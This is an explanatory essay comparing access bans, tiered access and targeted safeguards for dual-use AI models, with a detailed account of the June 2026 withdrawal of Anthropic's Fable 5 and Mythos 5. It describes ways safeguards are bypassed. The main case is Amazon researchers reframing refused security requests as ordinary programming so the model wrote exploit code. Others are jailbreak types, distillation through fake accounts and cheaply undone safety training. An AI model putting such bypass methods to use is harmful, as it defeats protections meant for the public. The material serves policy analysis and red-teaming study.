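# Access bans and targeted safeguards for dual-use AI capabilities: which works better, and when

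## What are the ways to restrict a dual-use AI model?

A dual-use capability is one that helps both protective and harmful work. Large AI models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text and code to answer requests and carry out tasks on a computer, have such capabilities in many fields. Those in computer security and biology worry developers and governments most. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or break into it, so somebody has to decide who may use the model and for what. The options range from never releasing a model outside the laboratory to releasing it to everyone and blocking a limited set of requests. The US company Anthropic moved across much of that range within a few days. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters on June 9, 2026, took it offline for everyone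 on June 12 after a government order, and brought it back on July 1.

### Dual use in software and in biology

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code." A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do what its owner never intended. One person sends the request to learn what to patch, while another wants to know where to aim an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Both can send the same words and the same code, and a good answer would be the same for each.

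Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. Ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems are at one extreme because they help attackers far more than defenders, while debugging and installing patches are at the other. The two classes in between are a low-risk one, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, and a high-risk one, which includes writing exploits and penetration testing (breaking into a client's network, with permission, to show where it is weak). In the high-risk class, honest and criminal work differ in who does the work and who authorized it, and the text of a request rarely proves either.

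Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work that isolated the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, says that a model's detailed knowledge of virology could speed up the development of a bioweapon or a vaccine, depending on who uses it and why, and that few harms can be recognised without that context.

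How much a dangerous answer matters also depends on what the person could have found elsewhere. Uplift is the ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools give. A substitute is another model or tool that gives an excluded user the same capability, and where a good one exists, the uplift is close to nothing. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before any other tool would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. The same ability gives none today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

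### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A provider's options for dealing with misuse depend mostly on where that file is stored. A hosted model stays on machines the provider controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model.

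Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, treats a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that hosts a model lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Once the information is out, nobody can take it back, and the first recipient can pass it to anybody. A developer also can't publish just enough of a model to allow only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it fully.

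Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a model's host can still do after release: watch usage, cap requests, close accounts, update filters or switch the model off. The host loses all of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is a poor replacement for them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid that training in Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. They grant that open weights have real benefits, including private use on people's own machines, independent audits and less dependence on a few companies, but they object to open weights for the most capable systems.

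People can also get around the limits of a hosted model. In distillation, they train another model to copy a stronger model's abilities, using only the stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes distillation on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the copied abilities can then reach the public without adequate safeguards. A thief who breaks into the provider's servers can also take the model's weights.

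### The measures, from bluntest to most targeted

Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a measure applied far from the point of use is blunt because whoever applies it can't see what the user is doing. A measure applied closer can spare harmless uses, but someone has to monitor and judge those uses. How blunt a measure is doesn't determine how well it works. For example, a sweeping ban that people easily get around takes a lot from honest users and prevents little misuse.

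The bluntest option is not to release the model. The developer keeps it for internal use, so outsiders get neither help nor harm from it unless someone steals the weights. This works for any model, hosted or not, because the developer hasn't yet released anything that would need to be recalled.

Withdrawal means taking a deployed model offline for all users. A host can do this within hours. Withdrawal cannot remove what users already have, such as flaws the model found for them, code it wrote, or a copy of its abilities made by distillation. Customers who built their work around the model also lose access. Shevlane notes a milder version, in which the host retracts only the one capability that has turned out to be harmful.

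Exclusion by country or nationality is one kind of access ban, a rule that bars a whole group, or everyone, from using a model regardless of their purpose. The widest kind is a withdrawal by government order. Governments usually exclude users by country or nationality through export controls, which limit what a company may supply to foreign countries or foreign people. To comply, the provider has to know who its users are. The June order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the ban on one group became a withdrawal for everyone. Even with perfect checks, nationality is a rough stand-in for intent, because such a rule excludes a foreign hospital's security team but admits a criminal who has a permitted nationality.

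Tiered access gives different users different levels of a capability. The provider checks an applicant's identity and purpose before unlocking more of the model. OpenAI began a trial of this kind for security work in February 2026. Companies run these schemes today, but Toh and Jain would have regulators set the tiers. They propose one tier for learning, one for research and development, and one for frontier systems. Each system would be rated on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its intended use and safety record. It would then go into the highest tier indicated by any one of these ratings, so a harmless declared purpose could not lower a powerful model's tier.

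General release with safeguards opens the model to everyone and tries to stop only the harmful requests. A safeguard is any measure that blocks or detects harmful use while leaving the rest of the model available. One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Another is a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as risky. When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can return a refusal or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic sent requests blocked by Fable 5's classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model.

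Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests (false positives) and sometimes miss harmful ones, and the provider decides which error to tolerate more. A provider more concerned about misses can add a safety margin, which means deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more harmful ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology, this meant blocking nearly everything. By August, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to let through far more everyday health questions and classroom biology, while still diverting virology, toxicology and molecular design. Providers can keep adjusting this kind of safeguard, which is hardly true of a ban.

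People also deliberately bypass safeguards with jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A real attack usually takes several steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get a request through the safety margin without reaching anything dangerous. It concedes that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

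The most targeted measure is to monitor use and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. The provider keeps records and looks for patterns that no single request would reveal. Honest users keep full access but lose some privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic on models of this strength to be stored for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Because the provider responds only after misuse has occurred, monitoring is better at stopping an attacker's later attempts than the first. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that responding afterwards suits harms that are slow or reversible, but that an attack on critical infrastructure may be over before any remedy arrives.

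### Changing the model instead of the access

All these measures leave the model's abilities unchanged. A developer can instead remove a capability during training, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data. Shevlane contrasts the two approaches with the example of a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses.

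Unlike access rules, removing an ability from a model leaves nothing for a jailbreak to unlock, even if the developer publishes the weights. But defenders lose the ability along with attackers, because there is no fuller version to give them, and anyone who holds the weights can try to train the ability back in. It may also be hard to remove one skill cleanly. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a task useful for gene therapy and potentially for designing dangerous viruses. Its strongest models beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. If an ability can grow out of general scientific skill, deleting the obvious training material may not prevent it.

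### One model in two forms

Anthropic combined these measures in Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It gave Fable 5 to everyone with the classifiers on. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones on. In early use, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no fallback, and Anthropic says the two models perform effectively alike in those sessions. When a member of the public asks for an exploit, Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, whereas a Glasswing member gets an answer from Mythos 5 itself.

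The choice of measure therefore matters even when the model stays the same. An order against the underlying model takes it away from both the public and the vetted defenders, whereas a stricter classifier on Fable 5 does not affect Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept this two-tier arrangement in later versions. In the September release, it let Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them, and at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so access depended on country as well as trust. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, again describes one model with two sets of safeguards, and organisations apply for the less restricted form.

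### History

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions followed in May, August and November, the last with about 1.5 billion parameters. This staged release left time to study the risks between versions. Meanwhile, a student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently rebuilt the model. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group did, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues found little sign of misuse over the nine months. However, they mostly watched public forums, where states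 and skilled criminals seldom appear, and could not tell from these whether the delay had helped or GPT-2 could do little harm anyway.

In 2022 Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version first and planning to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same year, Shevlane used the term "structured access" for an alternative in which the developer keeps possession of the model and controls each interaction with it. His early example is GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI sorted uses into generally safe, forbidden and case by case, and could cut off customers who broke the rules. Shevlane does not count GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at fake news, and anyone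 who downloaded one could alter it freely.

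## How can one tell whether a restriction reduces harm?

A restriction reduces harm only if less harm happens with it than would have happened without it, so judging one requires estimating the harm in both cases. Counting blocked requests or excluded users is a poor way to judge a restriction, because some of the people it stops would have got the same help from another tool, and some were only repairing software.

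### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. Marginal risk here means the extra risk of deliberate misuse that these models bring beyond closed models or older technology such as web search.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out a six-step framework for assessing the risk a model adds. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. The paper checks seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and finds six incomplete.

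Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases. They rated the marginal risk of attackers using models to find software flaws as low. Attackers had long had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until it breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit, while defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. They rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and defending against them looked difficult. The software rating applies to the models of early 2024 and assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, but an access ban can take that advantage away.

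Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and developers are inconsistent about which one they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Deciding whether to restrict a single model requires the post-AI baseline, because every other model stays in place, while judging whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous requires the pre-AI baseline. In both cases, the increase in risk should be expressed as an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

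Researchers have since tried to quantify marginal risk. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a developer estimates the harm expected if it deploys its AI assistant with safeguards, then subtracts the harm expected if it never deploys the assistant. The estimates depend on how much time an attack takes and how many novices would spend that long on it, so a safeguard that makes jailbreaks slow to find helps even if it eventually fails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates marginal risk separately for each kind of attack, such as ransomware against a small company. Its baseline assumes no significant use of AI, and the marginal risk is what AI adds when every attacker in the scenario uses it fully.

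These calculations cover only the harm that attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework gave no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it left out the downsides of not releasing.

### A formula for comparing restrictions

A simple formula can include both sides:

net benefit per month = A(1 − s)(1 − e)u − LD

- A is the number of would-be attackers.
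- s is the share of them who have a substitute.
- e is the share of the rest who evade the restriction.
- u is the extra harm each attacker does in a month with the capability.
- D is the harm that defenders prevent in a month with the model.
- L is the share of this defensive use that the restriction blocks.

The restriction makes no difference to attackers who have a substitute, which leaves A(1 − s) attackers. A share e of these get around it, so it stops A(1 − s)(1 − e) people. Each would have done u of harm, so the restriction prevents A(1 − s)(1 − e)u of harm. The formula then subtracts the protection that defenders lose. A positive result means that the restriction is better than leaving the model open to everyone. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls the conflict between preventing harm and preserving defenders' protection the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

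These invented numbers illustrate the formula. Let A = 100, u = 1 and D = 30, in any common unit of harm. A ban has e = 0.05 and L = 1, so few people evade it but defenders lose all of D. Safeguards have e = 0.2 and L = 0.1. If s = 0.2, 80 attackers have no substitute. The ban stops 76 of them and defenders lose 30 units, so the result is +46. The safeguards stop 64 and defenders lose 3 units, so the result is +61.

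| Invented case | Ban | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Few substitutes (s = 0.2), safeguards hold (e = 0.2) | +46 | +61 |
| Many substitutes (s = 0.9), safeguards hold (e = 0.2) | −20.5 | +5 |
| Few substitutes (s = 0.2), safeguards fail (e = 0.9) | +46 | +5 |

With many substitutes, any restriction can stop at most ten attackers, while defenders still lose 30 units under the ban, so the ban does more harm than good. The ban works better in the last case because the failing safeguards stop only 8 of 80 attackers.

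With s = 0.2, safeguards yield 80(1 − e) − 3 and the ban yields 46. These are equal when 1 − e = 49/80, so e is about 0.39. Safeguards can therefore let through more than a third of the attackers who have no substitute and still do better than a ban that lets through one in twenty. For any s, the ban yields 95(1 − s) − 30, so it is worse than no restriction once s exceeds about 0.68.

The ban's poor result with many substitutes assumes that defenders can't use those substitutes. If nine in ten of them could, defenders would lose 3 units instead of 30, and the ban would yield +6.5, compared with +7.7 for safeguards. Real values for s, e and L have to come from tests of rival models, records of how people get around bans and safeguards, and the experience of defenders who lose access.

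### When a substitute counts

The value of s is easy to overestimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six developers' safety policies took rivals' models into account. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time let them lower their own safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable protection. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little if attackers can use another, which in effect assumes that s is close to 1.

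For that to be true, attackers have to know that the other model can help them and be able to switch to it easily. Someone used to a famous hosted model may never learn that an obscure open-weight one is more capable, or may not have the computers to run it. Having both models must also give attackers no advantage over having only the other one. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using either alone. The developer also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, often from incomplete public documents. So s should include only the attackers who would switch and would achieve as much with the substitute.

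### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds e and s fixed, but both tend to rise. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that restrictions on offensive capabilities give their targets a reason to develop workarounds, so an estimate of e based on data from a restriction's first week will probably be too low.

Substitutes also become more common over time. Toner (2025) points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model is getting more expensive, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls fast. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at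 most. If s starts at 0.2 in the invented example and rises by 0.1 a month, the ban yields 46 in the first month, 8 in the fifth and −1.5 in the sixth.

A short-lived restriction can still be worth having, because it gives defenders time to prepare. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Repairs that defenders make in that period lower u in every later month, even after the restriction stops working. Suppose all 100 attackers eventually get the capability and would together do 100 units of harm a month. If preparation during the delay has halved u, it prevents 50 of those units each month for as long as the repairs hold. That benefit, which a month-by-month calculation leaves out, is larger than what the ban achieves directly in its best month.

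The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it, though, and a full ban takes away one of their tools. A scheme such as Project Glasswing, which gives the model to vetted defenders first, partly avoids this problem. Toner supports limited delays like this but opposes trying to keep a capability scarce indefinitely, which she expects to become more invasive and less effective. She concedes that the delay may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

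A monthly calculation leaves out whether a release can be reversed. The provider of a hosted model can repeat the calculation next month and change its decision, but nobody can recall published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for more cautious limits before an open-weight release than before a hosted one. A developer that is unsure of s or e has a reason to wait before publishing weights, even if this month's result favours release.

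A release also changes the calculation for later ones, because each new public model becomes a substitute for the next. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each model is the reason why 90% of attackers have a substitute for the other. Each also protects its own defenders by 30 units. A ban by either developer alone yields −20.5. If both ban access together, s falls back to 0.2, and they prevent 76 units of harm for 60 units of lost defence, a gain of 16. (Safeguards on both models would do better still, at +58.)

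Some critics reject marginal risk as a standard for release. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Finding a second laboratory that is just as careless would not excuse the first. The post adds that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by splitting it into smaller steps. Williams and colleagues fear that the least responsible developer will set the standard for the industry. These are good reasons for shared rules and a limit on total risk, but they do not make a ban on one model effective while an equally capable one stays online.

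The most serious omission is rare catastrophe, since u is an average and a very small chance of a very large disaster can account for most of it. Suppose each attacker who gets the capability also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster of a million units. That raises u from 1 to 2, and with s = 0.2 the safeguards are still better, by 125 to 122. If the chance is one in 100,000, u becomes 11 and the ban is better, by 806 to 701. The ban stops 12 more attackers than the safeguards do but deprives defenders of 27 more units, so it is better whenever u is above 2.25. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to know whether a model's u is above or below that threshold.

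Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit calculations poorly suited to safety decisions under this much uncertainty. Other industries set a ceiling on risk instead. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Planners for climate and natural disasters test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. Ziosi and colleagues note that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI. The formula is still useful for ordinary, repeated harm, and for showing which unknown number a disagreement depends on.

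### Why software and biology differ

In software, defenders can use the same model to find a flaw and write the repair, which then protects everyone who installs it. D is therefore large and arrives quickly, so a ban soon removes real protection. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of fuzzers, which found flaws on a scale no human could match and were freely available to attackers. Defenders used them too, and benefited more because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful; teenagers, for example, took down major shopping sites. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now. Organisations that lack the staff to install patches benefit little from a model that writes them.

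Defences against a pathogen take longer to put in place. A model may help to design a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. Toner's suggestions for biology include stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many strains, most of which take months or years of physical work. A pathogen can also spread from person to person, and the deaths it causes are irreversible.

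Both differences favour tighter restrictions in biology. If D falls from 30 to 5 in the first invented case and nothing else changes, the ban yields 71 and the safeguards 63.5. The two options then break even at an e of about 0.11, down from about 0.39, so the safeguards have to be much harder to evade to justify keeping the model open. Any real chance of a pandemic raises u, which further strengthens the case for tighter restrictions.

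A ban may not be the right response in biology, however. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill, so a model removes only some of the barriers. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders whichever model a customer has used, if any. A low D also leaves out most of what biologists do with a model, such as developing drugs for ordinary diseases, and a fuller calculation would count the loss of that work against a ban.

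A restriction can also treat virology and software security differently. A provider can set a wide safety margin for virology, accepting that it will block some harmless requests, and still let software defenders use the model. Withdrawing the whole model because of a danger in biology would also take it away from those defenders.

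## What happened when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026?

Parts of the US government already distrusted Anthropic when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A newer dispute concerned Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5's predecessor, which Anthropic had been giving to selected organisations since April so they could fix flaws in their own software.

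*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts the dispute over Mythos, drawing partly on reporting by The Washington Post. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this company. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic revoked the telecommunications company's access without any such threat. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

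The two sides also disagree about whether the government agreed to the June release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company makes the weaker claim that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials complained Anthropic had not waited for the clearinghouse planned in President Trump's executive order of June 2. But the order set up voluntary vetting, so Anthropic had no duty to wait.

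### The Amazon report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. In the days after the release, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a way past some of them. The model refused a direct request for a security review but did much of the same work when the researchers presented it as ordinary programming. It identified a number of flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

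Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, the finding reached the government almost by accident. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass, but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

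### The shutdown on June 12

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to removing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

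At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before the company could give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. (Lawyers dispute whether those rules reach a hosted model at all.)

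Journalists who saw Lutnick's letter differ on how fully he explained the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why they were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both reports can be right if he named a type of danger without giving evidence for it.

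The order was poorly suited to stopping the bypass, because it left any American who learned Amazon's technique free to use it. It made more sense as a way to keep the models from foreign states. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., and some developers' automated jobs stopped partway through.

### The administration's case

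The next day, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who still advised the administration after serving as its AI and crypto czar, made its case on X. The blog thezvi reproduces his post with a critic's replies. Sacks argued that Fable 5 is Mythos behind guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the public gets Mythos's hacking abilities. He said Anthropic was responsible for fixing any hole in the guardrails, however small, because it had championed them and had promoted the idea that those abilities were dangerous enough to regulate.

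According to Sacks, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found such a hole. The administration asked Amodei to fix it or take the model down, and he refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. He also said that the administration had acted reluctantly, wanted Fable 5 back as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem, and was not continuing the Pentagon dispute.

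Unnamed officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which summarizes Politico's reporting. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Another official, responding to the objection that rival models had similar weaknesses, told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

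An administration official also told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Toner makes the same case for a short delay with her "adaptation buffer", but this delay also took the model away from defenders outside the government.

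Part of the administration's case holds even if the bypass was minor. Amazon got past some of the safeguards within two days of release, and officials thought Anthropic dismissed the finding. A developer that dismisses a small failure gives a government some reason to doubt how it would handle a large one. A commentator at Lawfare, who otherwise approved of Anthropic's precautions, also faulted the company, saying it "blew them off" when officials raised the concern. But neither Sacks nor the unnamed officials gave technical evidence that this failure was dangerous, so outsiders cannot check whether it was.

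### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

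Anthropic's larger objection was that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if applied across the industry, "essentially halt all new model deployments." It had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed, as they do against every developer's safeguards. It had therefore used several layers of protection to keep most successful bypasses narrow, and monitoring to detect the rest. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

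A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, but Anthropic did not offer a fix in its public statement that evening. It defended the existing safeguards and called the order a misunderstanding. It also did not mention the code that Fable 5 had written to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic acknowledged the code on June 30 but maintained that every model it had tested could produce the same demonstration.

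Much of the dispute depends on what the government asked for, and no one has published the request. As thezvi points out, "fix this jailbreak" is an easy demand to meet, even if the fix is unnecessary, but "make sure there is never another" is impossible. By Sacks's account, the government made the first demand. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's reluctance is hard to defend, because it later built the fix in about two weeks. Even so, it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in the 90 minutes its source described, so taking the models down was the only way to meet that deadline.

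### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

Anthropic showed the Amazon paper privately to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. She created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes that pay outsiders to report software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon paper.

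According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave the same requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. After Fable 5 produced repairs, they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she calls help with that work the most valuable thing a model can do for them.

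The same output can also look like an attack, because testing a repair often means trying to trigger the flaw. A test script may therefore show an attacker how to trigger it. Kahn (2026) adds in *'Fix this code'* that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the technique to search for weaknesses. He also notes that the technique did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos alarming, which was linking several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

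Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. She had seen a similar problem in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013, its members added controls on "intrusion software" worded so broadly that they also covered reporting flaws and responding to break-ins. She later served on the US expert group that helped win exemptions for defensive work.

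Her account is the most detailed public description of the evidence by anyone outside the companies and the government, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. Officials objected to her on political grounds, and one source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Those objections are irrelevant to her description of the experiment. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed an open letter against the controls, but she acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their support does not independently confirm its contents.

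### The suspicion of Chinese access

*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor on June 13, reported a separate motive. One person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Such a group could use the model to find flaws or try to copy its abilities by distillation. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

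According to Nolan's summary of this report, the group used the bypass that Amazon found. Albergotti's article does not include this claim. The difference matters because a hostile group's use of the bypass would be the first sign of real harm from it.

Unlike the bypass, a worry about China would explain why the order was based on nationality and why it covered Mythos 5. The vetted defenders already had Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, so they did not need to bypass Fable 5's. Taking the model away from them makes sense only if officials feared that it would leak through one of those organisations, or that Anthropic had chosen some of them badly. The government could have addressed either fear by asking Anthropic to remove the organisations it distrusted, as it had already done with the telecommunications company.

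### The return

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place, though contact continued. On June 18, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. Some trade sites wrongly give that date as the models' return, but Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that both were still offline. On June 27, Axios wrote in *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) that Fable 5 had been down for 15 days.

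Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick issued a letter removing the licence requirement for a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter allowed him to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and the next day the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved its return, although other agencies had judged it safe.

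Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners in the US and abroad. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep these commitments.

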